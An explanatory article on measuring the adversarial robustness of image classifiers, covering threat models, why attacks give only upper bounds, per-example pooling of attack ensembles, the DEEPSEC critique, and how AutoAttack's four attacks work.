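# Per-Example Worst-Case Scoring Across Ensembles of Adversarial Attacks

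## Robust accuracy and what an attack can show

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. A good classifier can label nearly all ordinary photographs correctly and still mislabel one that somebody has deliberately altered, even when the change is too slight for a person to notice. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. Researchers study adversarial examples partly because some people have reasons to fool classifiers such as spam and malware filters, and partly because a deliberate search can find failures that ordinary testing misses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the second reason with a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

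Evaluators measure a model's robustness by running attacks, which are algorithms that search for an alteration to a test input that makes the model wrong. No attack is the strongest on every model, and an evaluator who runs five will usually get five different robustness figures for the same model. How to combine these figures depends on what each one is evidence of.

### The threat model and the budget

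Testing a classifier against attacks is pointless without limits on the attacker, since anyone can change the classifier's answer by replacing a picture of a frog with a picture of a truck. These limits make up the threat model, which Carlini and colleagues divide into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or a specific one (a targeted attack). Knowledge ranges from white-box access, where the attacker has the model's architecture and all its parameters, to black-box access, where the attacker can at most send inputs and read the answers. Capability is mostly how much the attacker may change the input. Evaluators state it as a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change allowed under a stated norm (a rule for measuring the overall size of a set of changes as a single number).

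The most heavily used dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with 10,000 images set aside for testing. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 values, each between 0 and 255. The usual budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any one value. The budget is a fraction because the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale, an attacker may change all 3,072 values at once, but none by more than 8, and each must stay between 0 and 255 so that the result is a valid image.

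*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines adversarial examples formally. Suppose a model correctly assigns an input x to class c. A second input z is an adversarial example for x if the model assigns z to a different class, the distance between x and z is at most ε, and z is a valid input.

The definition assumes that changes smaller than ε never alter what the picture shows. This is reasonable for photographs at 8/255 but fails at 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. Carlini and colleagues also acknowledge that norm-bounded attackers are a poor match for real ones, who have no particular reason to respect a limit on pixel values. They defend the setting because it is precise enough to measure, and because a model that fails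 here will almost certainly fail under more realistic rules.

### The quantity nobody can compute

True robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that no permitted change can make the model misclassify. For a model f and n test inputs x₁ … xₙ with correct labels y₁ … yₙ:

R = (1/n) · (number of i for which f(x′) = yᵢ at every permitted x′ around xᵢ)

The unaltered input is one of the permitted versions, so an image the model already misclassifies counts against R without any attack. R therefore cannot exceed clean accuracy, the share of unaltered inputs the model classifies correctly.

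Nobody can check every permitted change to an image. Even if an attacker may use only whole-number values, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted settings, which allows up to 17^3,072 combinations, a number with about 3,780 digits. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) instead search for the permitted change to each input that maximizes the model's loss (a score of how wrong it is). The search isn't guaranteed to find the maximum, and they acknowledge that one can never be certain an attack has found the most harmful example.

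So evaluators measure something else. They pick an attack a, let it return one altered version a(xᵢ) of each input, and count:

Rₐ = (1/n) · (number of i for which f(a(xᵢ)) = yᵢ)

If the model is right at every permitted version of xᵢ, it is right at a(xᵢ), which is one of them. Every input that counts towards R therefore also counts towards Rₐ, so R ≤ Rₐ. Measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy, whatever the attack.

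For a single input, a successful attack is therefore much stronger evidence than a failed one. It produces an altered picture that the model gets wrong, and anyone can check this by running the model on that picture once. A failed attack shows only that the model is right at the few points the search visited. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, describe the same asymmetry for whole defenses, where one working attack shows that a defense can be bypassed but the defender has to show that no attack can succeed.

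One wrong answer shows that a model is not robust on an example only if two conditions hold. The altered input must obey the threat model, so a successful attack at 9/255 is no evidence about a budget of 8/255. The model must also be deterministic, giving the same output each time it receives the same input, because a single wrong answer is not conclusive if answers vary from run to run.

Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counts 98 models on the CIFAR-10 track at 8/255 of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. Their mean clean accuracy is 87.49% and their mean robust accuracy is 53.44%. The most robust model reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. This means at least 24.72% of the test images are breakable, counting those the model gets wrong without an attack. The 75.28% is an upper bound on the model's robust accuracy, and further attacks can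 only lower it. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues reported 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. Three years later, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% on a model from that work at the same budget.

A lower bound on robust accuracy requires proof, for individual inputs, that no permitted change can break them. Carlini and colleagues note that such proofs mostly work on networks built to make them possible, and that these networks tend to look much less robust than the best unproven ones. Where a proof is available, it can bound the true value tightly. Croce and Hein tested a network trained for provable robustness on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a budget of 0.3. The proof guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 93.32%, and the network still classified 93.96% of the digits correctly under Croce and Hein's attacks. The true value therefore lies within a range of 0.64 points, or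 about 64 digits out of 10,000. For most models no lower bound is known, and attacks give only an upper bound.

### Three families of attack

Gradient-based attacks that maximize a loss first compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel value raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) moves every value once, by the full ε, in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, usually from a random starting point, and after each step moves any value that has changed by more than ε back to that limit.

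Minimum-change attacks instead search for the smallest change that fools the model. DeepFool, the Carlini–Wagner attack and FAB are examples, and they also use gradients. To score such an attack at a fixed budget ε, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, count a success only if the change it found is no larger than ε.

Query-based attacks use only the model's outputs, not its gradients. Score-based ones use the output probabilities. SPSA estimates a slope from the effect of small random changes, and Square Attack makes random changes and keeps the ones that help. Decision-based ones, such as the Boundary Attack, use only the final label. They take far more computation. Carlini and colleagues say it is not unusual for one to need over 100,000 queries, while a gradient attack converges in 100 to 1,000 steps.

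### Why they fail on different inputs

All of these are local searches over a complicated surface, and each can get stuck in its own ways. Some of the failures come from the objective. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy, the standard training loss, lowers the probability of the correct class, which does not always make another class the most probable. Suppose there are three classes and the first is correct. At one permitted point the model's probabilities are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.30; at another they are 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05. The cross-entropy loss is higher at the first point (0.92 against 0.80), so a perfect maximizer of that loss would choose the first point, where the model is still correct, and miss the adversarial example at the second. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) illustrates the same inconsistency with a small three-class network. An attack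 that maximizes the margin between the best wrong class and the correct one would avoid this failure, though it can fail in other ways.

How much combining different attacks matters depends heavily on the model. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the searches ended at many different places with very similar loss, which they took as a sign that no other gradient attack would do much better. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) tested a model trained with Mądry's method, adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images. Their gradient-free attack succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. They call this far from conclusive, but it suggests that different attack families mostly break the same inputs on such a model.

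On other models the attack families give very different results, usually because of gradient masking. A model masks its gradients when gradient-based attacks fail to find adversarial examples that exist within the budget, because the gradient does not lead to them.

Masking can arise from scale alone. A classifier computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores to probabilities. Multiplying all the raw scores by 1,000 changes no decisions, but the probability of the winning class then rounds to exactly 1 and the cross-entropy gradient to exactly 0, so PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 defense whose gradient was zero in almost every coordinate for this reason. Dividing its raw scores by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness. Another defense in their tests had 93.52% clean accuracy, 89.48% accuracy under a gradient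 attack on the cross-entropy loss, and 0.00% under a gradient attack on a loss that ignores scale. An upper bound of zero is exact, so the model had no robustness at this budget, though an evaluator who ran only the cross-entropy attack would have ranked it among the best ever built.

Training can also mask gradients unintentionally. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) found in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that when models were trained against single-step attacks, the loss became sharply curved close to each image, so a single gradient computed there pointed the wrong way. A single-step attack computed on one such model caused it to make errors on 26.6% of 10,000 images, while the same kind of attack computed on a different model and transferred to it caused errors on 36.3%. The transferred attack used less information about the target model, so it should not have done better if the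 target's gradients were useful. Athalye and colleagues list this among the warning signs of masking, along with random sampling that finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks do not, and a larger budget that brings no more successes.

Gradient masking is not rare. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a 2018 machine learning conference that claimed to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and the seventh in part. Uesato and colleagues' gradient-free attack cut the robust accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans up an image before classifying it, from 75% to 10% on CIFAR-10. However, Carlini and colleagues point out that query-based attacks do badly against models that behave randomly.

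### The input-by-attack table

Totals conceal most of this. On the Mądry model, two of Croce and Hein's four attacks, one that maximizes cross-entropy and one that seeks the smallest change, each left exactly 44.75% of the images standing. Nobody can tell from the two totals whether those are the same images. To find out, one has to keep the result for every input under every attack, which fits naturally in a table with one row per input and one column per attack. A cell holds 1 if the input survives that attack (the model's answer is still correct) and 0 if it does not. Here is an invented example with ten inputs:

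| Input | Loss-maximizing attack | Minimum-change attack | Query-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Survive | 50% | 50% | 70% |

The average of a column is the robust accuracy under that attack. The model gets input 3 wrong even when the input is unaltered, so every entry in its row is 0. Evaluators commonly score such inputs this way. For example, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) includes the prediction on the clean image when it takes the worst result for each input.

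The two gradient-based attacks both give 50% robust accuracy but differ on inputs 5 and 6. The query-based attack is much the weakest of the three, yet it is the only one that breaks input 7. Each 0 in the table shows that the model fails on that input, because the attack produced an adversarial image that anyone can check. A 1 shows only that a particular attack failed to find such an image. Inputs 1, 2 and 9, which survived all three attacks, may therefore be robust, or a fourth attack might break them. When the attacks give mixed results, as on input 5, a single 0 is enough for the pooling rule to count the input as broken.

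## Counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds

In the invented example with ten inputs and three attacks, the model's robust accuracy is 50% against the best single attack, and 30% if the evaluator counts every input that any attack broke. Goodfellow (2018) argues in *New CleverHans Feature* that papers should report the lower figure. He had added a tool to CleverHans, a public library of attack code, for what he calls attack bundling, which means running several attacks on each input and keeping whichever result is worst for the model.

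### Three ways to report several attacks

Goodfellow works with error rates, the share of inputs the model gets wrong, so a 40% error rate is a robust accuracy of 60%. The simplest report, which he calls a Many Attack Table, lists one error rate per attack. His made-up example is a model with 1% error on unaltered inputs and 3%, 11% and 99% error under three attacks. Researchers often use such tables to argue that a defense is strong because it does well against most of the attacks listed. Goodfellow considers this a misuse, since an attacker would use the attack that causes 99% error. He thinks the table is still useful for diagnosis because it can reveal gradient masking.

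A Worst Attack Table adds a column with the largest error rate in the row, here 99%. This is best-single-attack accuracy, stated as an error rate. Goodfellow prefers it to the bare list because it at least describes a sensible attacker, who tries many attacks and then deploys the most damaging one. However, this attacker has to use the same attack on every input, which the usual threat model doesn't require.

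Bundling lets the attack differ from input to input. The evaluator takes the worst result for each input, then averages over the inputs to get pooled robust accuracy. Goodfellow's smallest example has two inputs and two attacks, each of which fools the model on a different input. Both attacks have a 50% error rate, so a Worst Attack Table shows 50%, but the bundled error rate is 100%.

### Why pooling never raises the estimate

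Let c(i, k) be the entry for input i and attack k in the input-by-attack table (1 for survival, 0 for a break). For n inputs:

Best-single-attack accuracy = min over k of [ (1/n) · Σᵢ c(i, k) ]

Pooled robust accuracy = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ min over k of c(i, k) ]

Both formulas average over inputs and take a minimum over attacks, and they differ only in the order. In the pooled formula, the minimum is over one row of the table, so it is 0 if the row contains a 0.

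To see that pooled accuracy is never the higher of the two, pick any attack j. For every input i, the smallest entry in the row is no larger than the entry for attack j:

min over k of c(i, k) ≤ c(i, j)

Averaging both sides of the inequality over all inputs gives pooled accuracy on the left and accuracy under attack j on the right. This holds for every j, including the attack with the lowest accuracy, so pooled accuracy is at most best-single-attack accuracy. The two are equal only when one attack breaks every input that any of the attacks breaks.

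Pooled accuracy also can't fall below true robust accuracy R, provided the model is deterministic and every attack obeys the threat model. An input that no permitted change can break survives all the attacks, and so it counts as a survivor in the pool. Therefore:

R ≤ pooled robust accuracy ≤ best-single-attack accuracy

The pooled bound is at least as tight as the bound from the best single attack. Goodfellow describes when each is exact. The best single attack gives R exactly if it succeeds on every input that can be broken. The pool gives R exactly if at least one of its attacks succeeds on each of those inputs, which is a much easier condition to meet because no single attack has to succeed on all of them.

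In another invented example, attack A breaks inputs 1 to 4, attack B breaks inputs 3 to 5, and attack C breaks inputs 1 and 2.

| Input | Attack A | Attack B | Attack C | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Survive | 60% | 70% | 80% | 50% |

The best single attack leaves 60% of the inputs unbroken, and the pool leaves 50%. The difference comes from input 5, which only B breaks. A also breaks every input that C breaks.

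An evaluator who knows only each attack's success rate, meaning the share of inputs it breaks, can still bound the pooled success rate. The pooled rate is at least the highest single rate, because the pool breaks every input the best attack breaks. It is at most the sum of the rates, because the sum counts every input the pool breaks at least once. In the example the rates are 40%, 30% and 20%, so the pooled rate must lie between 40% and 90%. It is 50%, near the bottom of that range, because the attacks mostly break the same inputs.

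The sum of the attacks' success rates is a loose upper limit on the pooled rate if the model makes mistakes without any attack, because those inputs are counted in every attack's total. An evaluator who knows the clean error rate can count it once and add only what each attack breaks beyond it. For example, if the clean error rate is 10% and three attacks each have a success rate of 20%, the plain sum is 60%, but the corrected limit is 10% + 3 × 10% = 40%.

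### How large the gap can be

Goodfellow's extreme case has n inputs and n attacks, where attack i breaks only input i. Each attack has an error rate of 1/n, but counting an input as broken if any attack succeeds gives an error rate of 100%. As n grows, the error rate of the best single attack approaches 0%, even though an attacker can fool the model on every input. With the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and as many such attacks, robust accuracy would be 99.99% under the best single attack and 0% under all the attacks together.

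Even with a few attacks, the strongest one alone can break far fewer inputs than all of them together. If the strongest of K attacks breaks a share s of the inputs, all K together break at most K × s. The gap is greatest when each attack breaks a different 1/K of the inputs. For example, four attacks could each break a different 25% of the inputs and together break all of them.

Real attacks overlap far more than this. On the Mądry model, pooling Croce and Hein's four attacks lowered the best single-attack accuracy by at most 0.71 points (from 44.75% to 44.04%), or 71 images out of 10,000. Goodfellow's demonstration also shows a small gain. He attacked an MNIST model at a budget of 0.3 with two versions of PGD, one with 40 steps and one with 1,000. Bundling both with random noise, to guard against gradient masking, was only slightly stronger than the 1,000-step version alone. Adding several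 random restarts of each attack made the bundle stronger. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the worst single attack is often very close to the per-example result, but they still call per-example reporting "strictly more useful".

Attacks can also disagree widely without a large gap between the best single attack and the pool. On the defense that Croce and Hein cut from 89.48% to 0.00% by changing the loss, the two figures agree because one attack broke every input. Pooling makes the most difference when several attacks each break a different subset of the inputs. An evaluator can only tell whether this is the case by comparing the attacks input by input, and that comparison also gives the pooled figure.

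The gap also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two attacks break the same five of ten inputs on one model, but on another model they break four each, with no overlap. The best single attack leaves the first model with 50% accuracy and the second with 60%, but pooling the attacks leaves them with 50% and 20%, which reverses the ranking. Carlini and colleagues give a related reason for per-example scoring. Without it, authors end up stating that defense A is more robust against attack X while defense B is more robust against attack Y, which doesn't show which defense is stronger. Pooling gives each defense one figure under one threat model, so the defenses can be compared.

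### Pooling the smallest successful changes

Everything so far assumes a fixed budget, but the results of minimum-change attacks pool in the same way. Let d(i, k) be the size of the smallest successful change that attack k found for input i, with d(i, k) infinite if the attack found none. The pooled distance for an input is the smallest of these over all the attacks:

d(i) = min over k of d(i, k)

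Pooled robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of inputs with d(i) greater than ε. Here are invented results for five inputs, in units of 1/255 under the ℓ∞ norm. The model gets input 5 wrong even when the input is unchanged, so d(5) = 0.

| Input | Attack D | Attack E | Pooled distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 7 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

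At a budget of 8, attack D fails on inputs 2 and 4 and attack E fails on inputs 3 and 4, so accuracy is 40% under each attack alone. Only input 4 has a pooled distance above 8, so the pooled accuracy is 20%. The pooled distances also give the accuracy at every other budget. It is 80% at a budget of 0 and drops to 60% at 3, 40% at 6, 20% at 7 and 0% at 11. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting this curve and note that it takes little compute for minimum-change attacks, because the evaluator only has to sort the distances and move a threshold along them.

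Each distance is an upper bound on the true minimum distance, since a better attack might find a smaller change. The pooled curve is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy at every budget, and it lies on or below the curve of each attack. Likewise, the mean pooled distance is an upper bound on the true mean and is never greater than the mean for any single attack. In the example, it is 5.4, compared with 6.2 for attack D and 6.4 for attack E.

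For attacks that work at a fixed budget, Dong and colleagues use a line search followed by a binary search to find the smallest ε at which the attack succeeds on an input. The binary search repeatedly halves the interval that must contain the answer, so it takes much less computation than running the attack at every budget on the plot. It assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at all larger ones. An adversarial example found at one budget remains valid at larger ones, because a change of size 5 is also allowed under a budget of 8, but a particular attack may succeed at 5 and then fail when run at 8. Pooling avoids the problem if the evaluator keeps the examples already found.

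Goodfellow also applies bundling to defenses that refuse to answer when the model's confidence is below a threshold. The attacker then needs a wrong answer with high confidence, so the best altered version of an input is the one that makes the model most confident in a wrong class. For a single input, the attacker doesn't need to know the threshold, as long as it is at least one half. An attacker who only wants to maximize the error rate should stop working on an input once one attack fools the model, while an attacker facing a threshold should continue until the model's confidence in a wrong class exceeds it.

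### How the rule entered the literature

Goodfellow notes that choosing the strongest attack for each case is a common principle in computer security, though he doesn't know where it originated. In work on adversarial examples, Athalye and colleagues stated it early in 2018, in a short passage on attacks designed for a particular defense. They suggest running many attacks and reporting the mean over images of the minimum over attacks, as opposed to the minimum over attacks of the mean over images. They present this as one useful approach, without proving anything about it or estimating how much it matters.

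The rule did not catch on immediately, even among its proponents. In May 2018, Carlini published *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, a list of advice based on a talk about the same paper, which he co-authored. He recommends comparing defenses against the worst attack, so a defense that does better against FGSM but worse against PGD counts as the weaker one. This is Goodfellow's Worst Attack Table, and the list does not mention scoring each input separately. Carlini later marked the page as out of date and referred readers to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

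In his report, Goodfellow named the technique, provided an implementation, and worked out how far the largest error rate from any single attack can fall below the true one. In February 2019, Carlini and colleagues included the rule in their checklist, using the same pair of formulas as Athalye and colleagues. They listed it under special-case pitfalls, the lowest of the checklist's three tiers, although they also call for comparing attacks per example in one of the top-tier items. Athalye, Carlini and Goodfellow all co-wrote the 2019 paper, so these sources are not independent endorsements, but the argument for the rule is an inequality that anyone can check.

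### Averaging over attacks

An evaluator could instead average the accuracies over all the attacks. In the example with attacks A, B and C, this gives (60% + 70% + 80%) / 3 = 70%, well above the 60% accuracy under the strongest single attack. The average also rises when the evaluator adds attacks that don't work. A fourth attack that breaks nothing raises it to 77.5%, though the model has not changed. Pooled accuracy stays at 50%, and adding an attack can never raise it.

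*A critique of the DEEPSEC Platform for Security Analysis* (Carlini, 2019) found this mistake in a published benchmark. DEEPSEC, a 2019 platform for comparing attacks and defenses, ranked defenses by their average security over all the attacks and put a defense called NAT first on CIFAR-10. According to Carlini, actual attacks had already shown that NAT has lower accuracy than Mądry's adversarial training under every measure of distance. He argues that security differs from ordinary fault tolerance because it requires worst-case analysis.

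The NAT ranking does not isolate the effect of averaging, because DEEPSEC had other problems. It created its attacks on undefended models and replayed them on the defended ones, and some of its attack code was faulty. It reported a 30.4% success rate for FGSM on MNIST, while Carlini's version reached 66% on the same model. Pooling the attacks would not have fixed these problems, since several weak attacks may still be weak when combined.

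DEEPSEC also averaged over different threat models. According to Carlini, a reported robustness of 60% would mean that an attacker fails 60% of the time after picking a norm at random and then picking one of the attacks for that norm at random. The attacker would pick ℓ∞ half the time, ℓ2 (straight-line distance) 45% of the time and ℓ0 (the number of values changed) 5% of the time. No real attacker would choose attacks this way. Likewise, pooling an ℓ∞ attack with an ℓ2 attack makes sense only if the threat model allows the attacker to use either kind of change.

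Carlini also criticized DEEPSEC for scoring each attack only on the altered images that had already fooled the undefended model. Against one defense, an attack called LLC had a 39% success rate, but it was scored on only 134 of the 1,000 images. Its stronger iterative version, ILLC, had a 16.3% success rate on all 1,000. LLC therefore looked much more effective, although it fooled the defended model on about 52 images and ILLC fooled it on 163. Pooled accuracy requires an entry for every attack on every input, so an attack that produced nothing for an input should be recorded as having failed on that input, not as a missing value.

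Carlini also noticed that in DEEPSEC's MNIST results, an attacker succeeded less often with a budget of 0.6 than with 0.2, even though a larger budget cannot really make an attacker worse off. Pooling by smallest distance prevents this inconsistency, because every success at 0.2 also counts as a success at 0.6.

### What the rule assumes about the attacker

Pooled accuracy measures robustness to an attacker who can run many attacks on one input, see which one fooled the model, and use it. Goodfellow states this assumption about the attacker and discusses several situations in which it fails.

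An attacker who can't query the model may do worse than the pooled figure suggests, because they can't see which altered version of an input worked. Goodfellow replies that they could train models of their own and choose, for each input, the version that fools the most of them, in the hope that it will also fool the target. This is only a partial answer, because the version they choose may still fail on the target. The problem disappears in the white-box setting, and also if the attacker can send inputs to the target and read the answers, since they can then test every version on the model itself. Carlini and colleagues recommend white-box evaluation partly because a model that withstands white-box attackers will also withstand black-box ones, while the reverse does not hold.

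If a model's outputs are random, its feedback may mislead the attacker, because a version of an input that worked once may fail the next time. The attacker then has to judge each version by its average result over several calls.

The operator of a service may also punish experimentation, for example by banning accounts that seem to be trying out many attacks. Goodfellow replies that a white-box attacker can test attacks on their own copy and send the service only the version that worked, so the operator never sees the failed attempts. This reply doesn't apply to a black-box attacker, who has to test on the live service. A ban may protect against such an attacker in a way that pooled accuracy doesn't account for.

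The rule is hardest to justify when the attacker does not know the input in advance and has little time once it arrives. An attacker who knows the input can prepare for as long as necessary, and one who has plenty of time can wait for the input and then run every attack. But someone altering a live video feed might have a fraction of a second per frame, which may be enough for one attack but not for ten. Goodfellow concedes that this attacker may not be able to bundle attacks, even with a perfect copy of the model, and he does not answer this objection.

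Others have argued against limiting the attacker's computation in general. Athalye and colleagues say that a defense that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than an otherwise equal one that takes one second. Carlini and colleagues add that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000, and they recommend assuming an "infinitely thorough" attacker who spends as much time as necessary. These arguments work well against an arbitrary cap on computation, but a threat model can include a real deadline, because the deadline is part of the attacker's situation.

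Whether the deadline should affect the score depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. True robust accuracy depends on whether any allowed change could fool the model, regardless of how long that change takes to find, so an evaluator looking for worst-case errors should count every successful attack, however slow. An evaluator predicting how often a particular hurried attacker would succeed should include only attacks that fit within the deadline. If that attacker must choose one of these attacks before seeing the input, best-single-attack accuracy is the better estimate.

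## AutoAttack: how a standard ensemble is run and what each attack adds

An evaluator who pools attacks still has to choose which ones to run and how to set them up. Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow the checklist by Carlini and colleagues could overestimate robustness, and they attributed this to the need to tune attacks by hand for every new defense. They proposed AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks that uses the same settings for every model, dataset and norm. They recommend it as a minimal test for new defenses and do not claim that it is the strongest attack possible. The RobustBench leaderboard uses it as its standard test.

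| Attack | What it looks for | Uses gradients | Effort per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | A change that maximizes cross-entropy | Yes | 1 run of 100 steps |
| APGD-T | A change that produces a chosen wrong class | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target class |
| FAB-T | The smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class | Yes | 9 runs of 100 steps, one per target class |
| Square Attack | A change that lowers the correct class's lead, by random search | No | 1 run of up to 5,000 queries |

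The introduction to the 2020 paper mentions five restarts for each gradient-based attack, a leftover from an earlier version of the ensemble.

### Gradient ascent without a step size

PGD needs a step size, and the best value differs from model to model. With a poor choice, the loss stops improving after a few steps, and the model looks more robust than it is. Auto-PGD, or APGD, adjusts the step size during the attack, so the evaluator only has to choose the number of steps.

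APGD starts with steps of 2ε, wide enough to move a pixel value from one end of its allowed range to the other. Each update adds a quarter of the previous move to three quarters of the new step, then moves any value outside the budget back to the limit. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss. It also halves the step size if it didn't change it at the last check and the best loss hasn't improved since then. After halving, it continues from the best point found so far. The early checks are further apart to give APGD time to explore the allowed region before it refines what it has found.

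Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD, with and without momentum and at three step sizes, on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. The average improvement was small, with APGD leaving 54.00% of inputs unbroken and the best fixed setting leaving 54.84%. APGD's main benefit is that nobody has to choose a step size. On most of the models where PGD did clearly better, its largest step size, 2ε, worked best. Croce and Hein suspect that these models have uninformative gradients and that PGD with such large steps works more like a random search.

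APGD-CE was not the most effective of AutoAttack's four attacks on any of the 49 deterministic models in the main test. The ensemble still includes it because cross-entropy is the most widely used loss and works best against randomized defenses. APGD-CE also takes the least compute of the four and sometimes succeeds where FAB-T and Square Attack fail. On one CIFAR-10 defense, which regularizes the model's Jacobian (the matrix of its gradients) during training, APGD-CE left 2.06% of images still classified correctly, while FAB-T left 58.13% and Square Attack left 71.43%.

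### A targeted loss that ignores scale

APGD-CE inherits the two weaknesses of cross-entropy, which are its sensitivity to the scale of the raw scores and its loose connection to the model's decision. APGD-T runs the same search on a different loss, the targeted difference of logits ratio (logits are the raw scores). Let z_y be the raw score of the correct class, z_t the score of the target class, and z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest scores. The loss is:

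L = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

Suppose the scores are 5, 4, 2 and 1, the first class is correct and the second is the target. The loss is then −(5 − 4) / (5 − 1.5), or about −0.29. Multiplying every score by 1,000 scales the top and bottom of the fraction equally, so the loss stays at −0.29 and its gradient doesn't vanish. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive exactly when the target class scores higher than the correct one, so the model is wrong whenever the loss is positive.

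The denominator averages the third- and fourth-highest scores. If it used only the third, the numerator and denominator would be equal whenever the correct class scored highest and the target class third-highest. The loss would then be −1 at every nearby point, so the search would have no gradient to follow.

The Carlini–Wagner loss, an older alternative, is the highest wrong-class score minus the correct-class score. It is positive when the model misclassifies the input, but its size still depends on the scale of the scores. Across all 43 models, the untargeted ratio loss was up to 21 points better than the Carlini–Wagner loss and never more than 5 points worse.

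APGD-T runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the unaltered input. This covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of 99 on CIFAR-100. Separate runs reduce the risk that the search gets stuck moving toward one wrong class when another was within reach, as can happen in an untargeted attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted version was stronger in 35 of 36 comparisons, once by 12.48 points. Croce and Hein gave it nine runs and the untargeted version five, so some of the advantage may come from the extra computation.

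### The smallest change and the random search

FAB-T looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the model predict a target class instead of the correct one. At each step it approximates the boundary between the two classes by a flat surface and moves the input towards that surface while staying close to the original. It uses gradients of the raw scores instead of a loss, so an unsuitable loss doesn't affect it. On a CIFAR-10 model with 81.30% clean accuracy, accuracy was 79.67% under APGD-CE and 40.73% under FAB-T. An untargeted version would need gradients for every class at every step, which takes too much time and memory on ImageNet with its 1,000 classes. FAB-T uses nine targets, so the time and memory it needs don't depend on the number of classes.

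All three of these attacks fail if the gradients are useless, but Square Attack needs only the model's output scores. It changes the pixels in a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it brings the model closer to an error. The squares shrink as the search goes on, and the altered image stays near the limit of the budget throughout. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko et al.) reports that on ImageNet the attack needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries on average than the best earlier score-based ℓ∞ attack.

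Square Attack covers a weakness of gradient-based attacks that showed clearly on k-winners-take-all, a defense that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which outputs are kept, so the model's scores jump abruptly and the gradient at one point gives little information about nearby points. FAB-T broke no additional images on this model, but Square Attack cut its accuracy from 79.28% to 20.44%.

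### Running the attacks in sequence

AutoAttack runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square Attack in that order, and each attack receives only the inputs that survived the earlier ones (Melis, Scionis et al., *Less is More?*, 2025). The inputs that survive all four determine the pooled robust accuracy. Running the attacks in sequence leaves gaps in the input-by-attack table, but only in rows that already contain a 0, so the gaps cannot affect the pooled accuracy.

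The order of the attacks changes how much computation they need and which attack is credited with breaking an input. In the example with three invented attacks and ten inputs, A breaks inputs 1 to 4, B breaks 3 to 5, and C breaks 1 and 2. A and B each take 1 unit of computation per input, and C takes 10.

| Order | Credited to A | Credited to B | Credited to C | Total cost | Inputs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
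| A, B, C | 4 | 1 | 0 | 66 | 5 |
| B, A, C | 2 | 3 | 0 | 67 | 5 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 3 | 2 | 113 | 5 |

An input survives the sequence only if it survives every attack. The order of the attacks therefore doesn't change the number of survivors, as long as the model is deterministic and each attack would return the same altered image for an input at any position in the sequence. Real attacks make random choices, so small differences are possible. When Melis and colleagues switched random starting points and gradient averaging on and off, AutoAttack's final success rate varied by at most 0.2 percentage points on three adversarially trained models.

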